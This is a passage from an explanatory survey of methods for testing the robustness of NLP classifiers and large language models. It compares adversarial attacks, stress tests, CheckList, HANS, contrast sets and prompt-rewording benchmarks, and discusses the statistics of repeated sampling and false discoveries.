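| Attack succeeds | c(x′) = c(x) | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Model is overstable | c(x′) ≠ c(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |

An adversarial attack that preserves the correct label can miss faults that appear only when the label changes. Consider a classifier that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. It correctly says that "I love the Cinderella story" entails itself. A synonym attack might change the second "love" to "adore", and the classifier would still correctly answer "entailment". If every synonym gives this result, the attack fails and the classifier looks robust. Changing "love" to "hate" would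 reveal the fault, because the classifier would still answer "entailment", but a good attack excludes that edit because it changes the correct label.

In the 2018 experiment by Naik and colleagues, false "entailment" answers made up an average of 86% of the classifiers' errors on the antonym test. Some classifiers had apparently learned particular antonym pairs. Of the pairs that both the best and worst models on this test got right, about 90% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both got wrong.

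Jia and Liang found overstability while keeping the correct answer the same, but they needed a task with room for an extra sentence. They also suggested reversing the search to look for edits that change the meaning but not the model's output. The difficulty is knowing the correct answer after such an edit. Naik's group labelled every antonym pair a contradiction, although they noted that swapping in an antonym doesn't always produce one. When three people checked 100 of the pairs, at least two agreed with that label for 86. One exception was a transcript of speech that ended in "yes", where changing "yes" to "no" didn't create a contradiction.

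Since all the antonym items have the same label, a model that always answers "contradiction" would score 100%. A tester should mix in pairs that differ by a synonym, for which the correct answer is "entailment".

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that borrows from the testing of ordinary software. The tester works through a list of capabilities, including vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and who did what to whom. For each one, the tester considers three types of test:

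- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" can produce hundreds of them, including "I didn't love the food".
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a particular way, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

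Invariance tests check for oversensitivity using the same kinds of edits as an attack, but without a search. Directional tests can reveal overstability. Neither type needs the correct label of the original text, so the tester can use real, unlabelled messages.

In November 2019, the group tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Sentences such as "The food is not poor" should be rated positive or neutral, but Google's service failed on 54% of them, Amazon's on 29% and Microsoft's on 19%. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed on at least 90% of the sentences.

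Simple test sentences can reveal problems that realistic ones don't. A BERT classifier was right on 91.5% of the ordinary film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 85% of the template sentences with a negation at the end. A real review usually contains other clues to its sentiment, so the classifier can often get it right without handling the negation. The template sentences leave out most of those clues.

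The team behind Microsoft's service then spent about five hours using CheckList. They had already tested the service on public and private benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many errors that customers reported. They still thought of about 30 new tests, ran about 20 and found many faults they hadn't known about. Their ideas included testing hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied criticism such as "I wish it was good".

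A second study gave 18 people, split into three groups of six, two hours to test a BERT model that judged whether two questions were duplicates.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults worth fixing per person | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the improvement. Templates greatly increased the number of examples but added fewer than one serious fault per person. The groups were small, and participants rated the seriousness of their own findings, although an outside rater gave almost the same totals.

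CheckList depends on the tester's ideas, even though it provides a list to prompt them. An attack can find an error nobody would have thought to test for, such as a classifier that treats "feeble" as praise.

### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started with a suspected shortcut instead of a list of capabilities. They noticed that when a hypothesis in MNLI's training data used only words from its premise, the pair was labelled "entailment" in 2,158 cases and something else in only 261. A model that always answered "entailment" for these pairs would be right 89% of the time.

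The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 templates, and covers three shortcuts that a model might use to judge entailment. The broadest assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. The other two assume that it entails any unbroken string of its words, or any complete clause or phrase within it. For each shortcut, half of the pairs have the label that it predicts and half don't. For example, the broadest shortcut correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors".

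Four models answered almost all the items correctly when the shortcut gave the right label, but they usually scored below 10% when it gave the wrong label, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object.

Scoring the two halves of HANS separately is much more informative than a single low score. If the sentences were too difficult or badly labelled, the models should have done poorly on both halves. Crowdworkers found the items fairly hard, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on each half. The models did much better on one half than on the other, as they would if they relied on the shortcut.

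HANS also tests reliance on word overlap more directly than Naik and colleagues did. Their tautologies reduce the overlap without changing the correct label, so they show whether a model needs overlap to recognise entailment. HANS keeps the overlap complete and changes the label, which shows whether overlap is enough for the model to predict "entailment".

Researchers use the terms inconsistently. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of 69 papers, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) classify HANS as adversarial evaluation and the tests from Naik's group as stress tests, although neither set of items came from a search against a model. A more useful distinction is whether the test's creators used a model's answers to help choose the items.

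### Contrast sets

Templates produce simple, repetitive sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts edit real test items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. In an item about the order of two events, changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked" reverses the order. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts, often the dataset's creators, did not look at a model's answers while editing.

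Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit changes the model's answer without changing the correct one. Their main measure for contrast sets, consistency, is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

| Task | Original score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
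| Film reviews (BERT) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Numerical questions about a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Deciding which word a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The film-review figures suggest that when BERT failed a set, it usually gave both reviews the same label, which is overstability. Each set contains one original review and one edited version with the opposite label. BERT's error rate was 6.2% on the originals and 15.8% on the edited versions. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of sets that BERT failed. If the error rate on the originals also holds for the reviews that the experts chose to edit, nearly all the failed sets contain one error instead of two. With only two labels, one error in a set means that BERT gave both versions the same label.

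The researchers also tested themselves on items that others in the group had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not make the task noticeably harder for people.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Edits to sentence structure took 15 minutes each. This is slower than running a program, but a tester who reviews the output of an automatic attack also spends time on invalid texts.

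### Items that people write to fool a model

People can also search for adversarial examples by hand. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

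The group ran three rounds and trained a stronger model after each one. In the first round, 18% of the items workers wrote were confirmed errors. In the second and third, 8% to 9% were, and each confirmed error took an average of about five or six minutes of work.

People can invent new facts and sentence structures, so they can search a much larger space than a synonym attack can. But researchers have to identify the phenomena afterwards. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled the development items by hand by the kinds of inference they required. In an earlier sample of 500 items per round, Nie's group found that more than half depended on outside facts or additional reasoning.

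The finished test set is the same for every model, but it is biased against the models used to collect it because its items are ones those models got wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data as the models used in round three scored 20.4% on that round's test, while a BERT model that had also trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4%. RoBERTa scored higher on ordinary MNLI pairs, 91.0% to BERT's 86.3%. The order reversed on the adversarial test partly because the workers had been looking for RoBERTa's mistakes.

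### Stored attacks

AdvGLUE, the dataset presented in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), stores the results of earlier attacks for reuse. Wang's group ran attacks including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack against a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a RoBERTa ensemble on five standard tasks. They kept an example only if it fooled all three, and rejected word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree on the original label. They also added items from CheckList, Adversarial NLI, the 2018 stress tests and Jia and Liang's distractors.

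The model ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on the original tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE, where the best model, DeBERTa, scored 60.9. ELECTRA's low score shows that the stored examples can fool a model that nobody attacked to produce them. But 41.7 is not an after-attack accuracy. The set is harder than a random sample of attacks because it leaves out the many that failed to transfer, but it may be easier than a new attack on ELECTRA because nobody searched for that model's own weaknesses.

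The filtering rejected about 90% of the generated examples. The paper's abstract attributes this to changed meanings and misleading texts, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support that. About 60% to 80% of the examples failed because they didn't transfer to the other models or changed too many words. Roughly 30% to 50% of the examples that people read passed. An example can be valid even if it doesn't fool a second model, so the 90% figure is a poor estimate of how many attacks change the correct label.

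### Later results and how tests age

Because a stress test doesn't change, later researchers can use it to measure progress. Nie and colleagues ran the 2018 tests on RoBERTa a year later, after training it on their new data and tuning it on the tests' development sets. It scored 85.9% on antonyms and 80.6% on numbers, but only 62.2% on negation and 67.4% on word overlap. That left little room for improvement on the antonym test, because a perfect model would score about 86% if only about 86% of the test's labels are right.

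Two papers from 2025 still used HANS. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* used it, along with Adversarial NLI and synthetic stress tests, to evaluate language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* used it to study whether diagrams of a sentence's meaning help with inference. Following earlier work, it counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer, because HANS distinguishes only entailment from non-entailment. A model that never answers "entailment" scores 50% under this rule, so a tester should check accuracy on the entailment and non-entailment halves separately.

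Stored attacks are also still used. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) compared language models on altered versions of three sets of multiple-choice science questions. Among the general models, OpenAI's o4-mini lost the least accuracy on average, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Llama 4 Scout lost much more, despite doing well on the original questions. TextFooler's edits generally did the most damage. On open-ended questions, character edits also caused large drops for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, but word-swap attacks from 2019 still affected models released in 2025.

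*Decomposed Trust* (2025) tested compressed language models on AdvGLUE++, a later collection of stored attacks. It measured the net drop in accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones, so an answer that an edit happens to correct cancels out one that an edit makes wrong.

Public test items can end up in the training data of later models. Hiding the items prevents developers from training on them but makes the test harder to use. Because AdvGLUE's test items are not public, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used the small development set, which had 121 MNLI pairs and 78 pairs of questions. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margins of error are about 9 and 11 percentage points, too wide to separate similar models.

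Replacing old items with new ones would help, and programs can now write some of them. *VAULT* (2025) had Llama 4 Scout write difficult hypotheses for a small RoBERTa classifier and kept a pair only if three other language models all agreed on its label. This is the Adversarial NLI procedure with models in place of the human writers and checkers. It produces new items with less human work, though people should still check a sample. Prompt-rewording benchmarks apply the same kind of testing to the instructions that language models receive.

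### The methods compared

"Stress test" in the table covers both HANS and the 2018 tests. The costs leave out the time needed to set up the software.

| Method | Who picks the phenomenon | Source of labels | Comparing models | Coverage | Cost | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | Nobody; the search looks for any damaging edit | Original label, which people must check | Poor, since each model gets different texts | Any error in the search space | Tens to thousands of queries per input, plus review | This search found no error within its budget |
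| Stress test | Researchers, from an error analysis or a suspected shortcut | The rule or template | Good | Only the chosen phenomena | One query per item | The model handles these constructions |
| CheckList | The tester, with a list of capabilities | Template, or the expected effect of an edit | Good if the tests stay the same | Many capabilities, mostly simple items | A few hours for a first set | The model passes basic checks |
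| Contrast set | Experts on the dataset | The same experts | Good | Small changes to real test items | About 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items | The model gets the chosen variations right |
| Adversarial NLI | Crowdworkers, guided by a model's mistakes | Writer and at least two checkers | Biased against the models used in collection | Whatever the writers think of | About three to six minutes per confirmed error | The model avoids errors that fooled older models |
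| AdvGLUE | Mostly the designers of the attacks | Original label, confirmed by four of five people | Biased against BERT and RoBERTa | Mostly edits that fooled those two | One query per item, after costly filtering | Old attacks don't transfer; a new one might succeed |

No entry in the last column shows that a model has no errors of the relevant kind. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but can't confirm its absence, and that the same is true of adversarial tests and ordinary test sets. To rule out every error in a defined space, a tester has to try all the allowed texts or obtain a mathematical proof called a robustness certificate.

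### A plan that uses an attack and a stress test

Suppose a tester wants to compare two inference models, A and B, and has no particular weakness in mind. The numbers here are invented.

The tester first takes 300 pairs that model A answers correctly and tries every allowed single-word replacement in each hypothesis. This takes 12,000 queries, about 40 per pair. For 60 pairs, at least one replacement changes the model's answer, and reviewers confirm that 25 of these are real errors. In six of the 25, the edit changed "bought" to "purchased".

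Six errors are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the search picked them because they were errors. But they suggest a phenomenon to test, which is whether the models understand who bought something. The tester writes 200 premises such as "The museum bought the painting from the collector", with different buyers, sellers and objects. Each premise gets four hypotheses:

- "The museum bought the painting."
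- "The museum purchased the painting."
- "The collector bought the painting."
- "The collector purchased the painting."

The premise entails the first two but not the last two. As with HANS, the tester accepts either "neutral" or "contradiction" when a hypothesis names the wrong buyer. Three people check the labels of 100 randomly chosen items, and the tester then runs both models on all 800.

| Correct answers | Right buyer, "bought" | Right buyer, "purchased" | Wrong buyer, "bought" | Wrong buyer, "purchased" |
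|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Model B | 97% | 96% | 38% | 41% |

Model A makes 44 more errors on the 200 true statements when "purchased" replaces "bought", so the attack had found a real pattern. Model B handles both words equally well, and an attack that swapped them would rarely have succeeded. But Model B usually answers "entailment" even when the hypothesis names the wrong buyer. This is a much more serious fault, and no label-preserving attack on the true statements could have found it.

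The tester should report the two faults separately, because an average over all 800 items would hide what is wrong with each model. The next step is to attack model B on pairs from other subjects and rerun the 800 items with other verbs, such as "borrowed" and "inherited", to find out whether it confuses the two parties in general or only in sales.

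## Testing large language models

The inference models in that plan return one of three labels, whereas a large language model writes text, so a person or a program has to grade its answers. Many providers return no probabilities, which limits the tester to label-only search. The prompt usually contains an instruction as well as a question, and a search can reword either one. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt.

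It helps to record which part of the prompt an edit changed. If a model fails when "Choose the best answer" becomes "Pick the best answer", the developer can keep the wording that works. The developer can't do this when rewording a question causes the failure, because users write the questions.

### Grading free-form answers

A strict grader can make a model look unstable when only the format of its answers has changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models with 12 versions of each prompt. Across these versions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% when a program scored the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the written answers were correct. On maths problems, a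 program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from the language model judge.

People then graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. The other 27% got a right answer with some prompts and a wrong one with others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, this share was 48%. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that the prompt has little effect, which is fair for average accuracy but not for every question.

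Model judges are sensitive to wording too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each compared pairs of answers under two equivalent sets of instructions. The preferred answer changed on two of ten questions for one judge and on three for the other. Ten questions is a small sample, but a tester should at least keep the judge's instructions fixed.

Longer answers need closer reading because a summary can stay similar overall while a key name, relation or conclusion changes, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*.

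### When the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a temperature above 0, it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. At 0 it should always pick the most likely token, but in practice the output can still vary. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

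Many of those differences could be harmless changes of wording. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) measured differences in the answers themselves by asking four models 13 times which lines of a program contained a bug. On one set of Java programs, each model gave at least two different answers in between 42% and 65% of cases. The temperature setting also has no effect on some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

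Average scores hide most of this variation. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), total accuracy differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points across five runs. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that the variation remaining at temperature 0 comes from the few items where the model finds two options almost equally likely. An adversarial search tends to find those items, because almost any edit can change the model's answer to them.

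Suppose that a model answers a question wrongly on 4% of calls, even when nothing about the question changes. A search then tries 50 edits, none of which has any effect. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 87%.

On 100 such questions, the search would report about 87 failures, and none of them would be caused by an edit.

The tester should therefore send each apparent failure again, perhaps ten times. The call that found the failure doesn't count, because the search selected it for being wrong. If the true error rate is still 4%, the chance of four or more errors in ten new calls is about 0.05%. The 50 edits would produce two accidental flips on average, so the check adds about 20 calls per question. Requiring at least four errors reduces the chance of a false discovery from 87% to about 0.1%.

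The tester also needs to repeat the original question, since the model's error rate on it is unknown and may be well above 4%. If the edited version fails in seven of ten runs and the original in none of ten, Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.003. With four failures against none, the p-value is 0.09, and the tester needs more runs.

### Comparing an edit with other harmless edits

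Even when an edit changes a model's answer in repeated runs, the change should be compared with the effect of a control edit, such as a paraphrase. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure does not by itself show gender bias.

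A reanalysis of a study of medical advice tested each of two Llama models with four kinds of edit and three kinds of question. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit had a larger effect than the variation between repeated calls. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. Repeated calls therefore can't replace a control edit such as a paraphrase.

The results also depend on the size of the control edit. On two of the three kinds of question, the share of flipped answers rose from 5–6% to 13–14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a different control, 20 random word substitutions of the same length for each text.

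Paraphrases can be too strict a control if some of them change the meaning, because they can then flip answers themselves and raise the rate that the tested edit has to exceed. Small real effects can also be hard to detect by counting flipped answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B whether biographies described professors or nurses, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but the model's probabilities shifted clearly away from "professor" for women. A tester without access to probabilities could easily miss this shift.

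### "Same Meaning, Different Scores"

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording affects 23 language models, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several sizes of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen.

For the lexical version of each benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and the same model rearranged them, for example by making an active sentence passive. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, SQuAD has questions about a passage, and AMEGA asks for medical advice, which a language model scores out of 50. The table shows the average drop across the 23 models.

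| Benchmark | Lexical changes | Syntactic changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, F1 score | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

With nearly 16,000 MMLU questions, random variation can't explain a drop of 7.72 points, but the new wording may not always have kept the meaning. In one printed example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The lexical version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". Kostić and colleagues instructed Llama to preserve technical terms, but here it didn't, and they describe no human check of the rewritten questions. Syntactic changes can't cause this problem because they keep the original words. The gap between the two columns is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that models depend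 more on surface wording than on grammar.

The rewording changed the ranking of the models on some benchmarks. The group measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models swap places. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 for lexical changes and 0.99 for syntactic ones, so at most about three of the 253 pairs swapped. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ was between 0.87 and 0.93, which means roughly 9 to 16 pairs swapped. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on the lexical version of SQuAD.

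Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop from lexical rewording. This is partly because small models had fewer correct answers to lose. Gemma 3 270M, for example, got only 13.3% right before any rewording. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 235B lost almost the same number of points, but the loss was 14.7% of the original score for the 4B model and 11.0% for the 235B model. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

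### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes, including some that leave every word of the question intact. They divided them into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typing errors or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete very common words.
- Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
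- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question, by changing the words, the syntax or anything it likes.

The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, followed by the drop in percentage points caused by the most damaging change in each group. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Unedited | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
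|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

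Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, while the effect of padding varied enormously between models. This doesn't fit well with *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), which suggests that different kinds of change are largely interchangeable sources of noise. The word-level edits were valid, since a GPT-5 judge found that 99.8% of the riskiest ones left the question answerable, and human annotators mostly agreed with it on a smaller sample. However, few users make as many typing errors as this test did, where each word had a 50% chance of getting one.

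Some of the largest drops in accuracy probably occurred because the scoring program couldn't read the answers, rather than because the answers were wrong. The program accepted only an option inside a special tag. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, below the 20–25% expected from random guessing among four or five options.

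Lexical rewording lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 9.3 points in the test by Kostić and colleagues, whereas paraphrasing in Brittlebench lowered the model's score by only 0.8 points on average. The benchmarks differ, but so do the rewriting methods, and a change like "Ladder of necessities" could account for much of the gap. An average drop therefore describes a model's response to one way of rewording, and testers should be wary of quoting it as a general measure of robustness.

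A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks affected the ranking most. Asking Claude to reason step by step before answering reduced its average drop under three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right. Then

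Var(Y) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how often a change of prompt alters the result. Suppose a model is given four questions and gets two right with every version of the prompt, one right with half of the versions, and one right with none. The terms are then 0.172 and 0.063, so the prompt accounts for 27% of the variance. In the actual results, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

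These shares are upper limits, because the group ran each prompt only once and random variation counts towards the second term. A model can also have a high share and make few errors. If it got each question right in 90% of versions, the questions would not differ in difficulty, and the prompt would account for all of the variance.

On a programming benchmark, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the damaged words into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended calculation was still right, but the code wouldn't run. This failure is better described as copying the prompt's errors than as an inability to program.

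### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Both studies apply preset changes to every question and average the results. Brittlebench then picks the most damaging change in each group, but that change is the same for all questions, whereas an attack looks for the worst change to each question separately.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, each in 12 wordings, and each wording makes the model fail on a different five questions. Average accuracy and accuracy with the worst single wording are both 95%. But the model gets only 40 of the questions right in all 12 wordings, so its worst-case accuracy is 40%. An attack that tries many more wordings could lower this further.

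Average accuracy is the better guide to how often ordinary users will get a wrong answer, if the preset changes resemble what they write. It also suits comparisons between models, as a stress test does. Accuracy with the worst single wording helps a developer who has to choose one instruction for a product. Worst-case accuracy shows how many questions have at least one wording that fails, and searching for those wordings gives the tester examples to study. Worst-case accuracy matters most when a single failure would do serious harm or when someone is trying to cause one.

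An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) collected answers from 26 models, 30 to each original question and 30 to an altered version. The net change in correct answers was close to zero, but some questions could have become harder and others easier.

Random errors lower worst-case accuracy far more than average accuracy. A model that errs at random on 4% of calls has an average accuracy of 96%, however many wordings the tester tries. If the tester sends each of 12 wordings once, the model's worst-case accuracy will be about 61% (0.96¹²). Repeating the calls is therefore far more important for worst-case results than for averages.

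### Language models as writers and judges of tests

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a search called MASTER that uses one language model to write the tests and another to check them:

1. A rewriter changes the question while trying to keep its meaning.
2. The model under test answers the new version.
3. A verifier compares the two questions and checks the answer. If the meaning is the same and the answer is wrong, the search stops.
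4. Otherwise, the rewriter sees the result and tries again.

Five such conversations ran in parallel, with up to three rewrites each, so a question could have up to 15 versions. Qwen2.5 32B acted as both rewriter and verifier. The table shows the share of correctly answered school maths problems for which the search found a failure.

| Model under test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.0% |
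| Llama 3 8B | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27.3% |

Raising the limit to 50 rewrites per question increased the share of questions with a failure from 64% to 88% for Llama 3 8B. The fixed rewordings in an earlier benchmark, GSM-Plus, produced failures on 48% of the same questions. Part of that difference comes from the number of attempts, since GSM-Plus has at most eight versions of each question.

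MASTER works on computer science and common-sense questions as well as maths. With GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier, it found failures on about six of the 26 competition maths problems (23%) that a much stronger model, Qwen3 235B Thinking, had solved.

Hou and colleagues set the temperature of the tested models to 0 and ran a separate control for repeated sampling. The verifier's mistakes are a bigger concern because they accumulate over repeated attempts, as random errors do. If about 2% of rewrites changed the correct answer and still passed the verifier, 15 attempts would be enough to produce Qwen2.5 72B's 27% failure rate, even if the model solved every rewritten problem correctly. Using the same model as rewriter and verifier makes this more likely, so people should review a sample of the failures before anyone quotes the rate.

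The failures can look more general than they are when the second model is weak. Llama 3.2 1B failed 73% of the rewritten problems that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had failed, but it also fails 55% of the original problems. The stronger Llama 3 8B failed 40% of the same rewritten problems.

Automated rewriting can also test a system built from several components. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an older fact-checking pipeline with static keyword retrieval failed on 97% of claims, while pipelines based on large language models failed on 20% to 40%.

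### False patterns

Language models can also propose general failure modes, such as "the model makes errors when a question contains two dates". A proposal may be false even if every example behind it is real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing automated searches reported in their tests were false, depending on the method.

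Their remedy is to spend half of the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new outputs. Each test gives a p-value p, which they convert into an "e-value":

E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester picks in advance. If a pattern isn't real, its e-value is at most 1 on average, so a large value is evidence that the pattern is real. To keep the expected share of false patterns below α, the tester ranks the e-values and keeps the k largest, using the largest k for which

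k × Eₖ / K ≥ 1/α.

Here Eₖ is the kth largest e-value and K is the maximum number of patterns the tester planned to test. Suppose K is 20, α is 0.1 and κ is 0.5. A p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50. If only one pattern reaches 50 and the rest are near zero, the left side is 2.5, which is less than 10, so the tester reports nothing. If four patterns reach 50, the left side is 10 and the tester reports all four.

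This filter brought the share of false patterns down to about the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true ones on average. Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. A tester who plans for 100 patterns and tests only 20 uses a threshold five times too strict. The group's own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested and found more true patterns with the same guarantee. However, it requires limiting the search to a coarse summary of each result when choosing what to test next.

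Strict checks need a lot of data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for properties of questions that went with higher error rates, then rechecked each candidate on held-out questions. On 160 table-lookup questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% wrong when the answer needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and this pattern easily passed the recheck. But in simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. In the two larger set-ups, the difference had to reach about 36 points before the procedure found it 80% of the time. A tester who finds no pattern with a test of this size should collect more questions before concluding that the errors are unrelated.

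## Repairing a failure and testing again

Once a tester has confirmed a failure mode, the developer can try to fix it, usually by retraining the model on correctly labelled examples of the failure. Retraining also helps check the tester's description of the failure. If the description is right, the model should improve on examples of the failure that it wasn't trained on. If it improves only on the added examples, it may have memorised them, or the description may be wrong.

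Take the invented sentiment classifier that flips on 10% of negative reviews when "film" replaces "movie", compared with 3% for a similar change to another noun. Suppose the developer retrains it three times and the tester tries both edits on new reviews:

| Added training data | Flips from "movie" to "film" | Flips from the control edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% |
| Reviews edited with the rule | 3% | 3% |
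| As many reviews with a different noun replaced | 9% | 2% |

The copy trained with no added data is necessary because a new random start alone can change a model's errors. Here, only training on the reviews edited with the rule fixes the problem, so the failure does concern these two words. If training on other nouns had worked equally well, "general instability" would describe the failure better.

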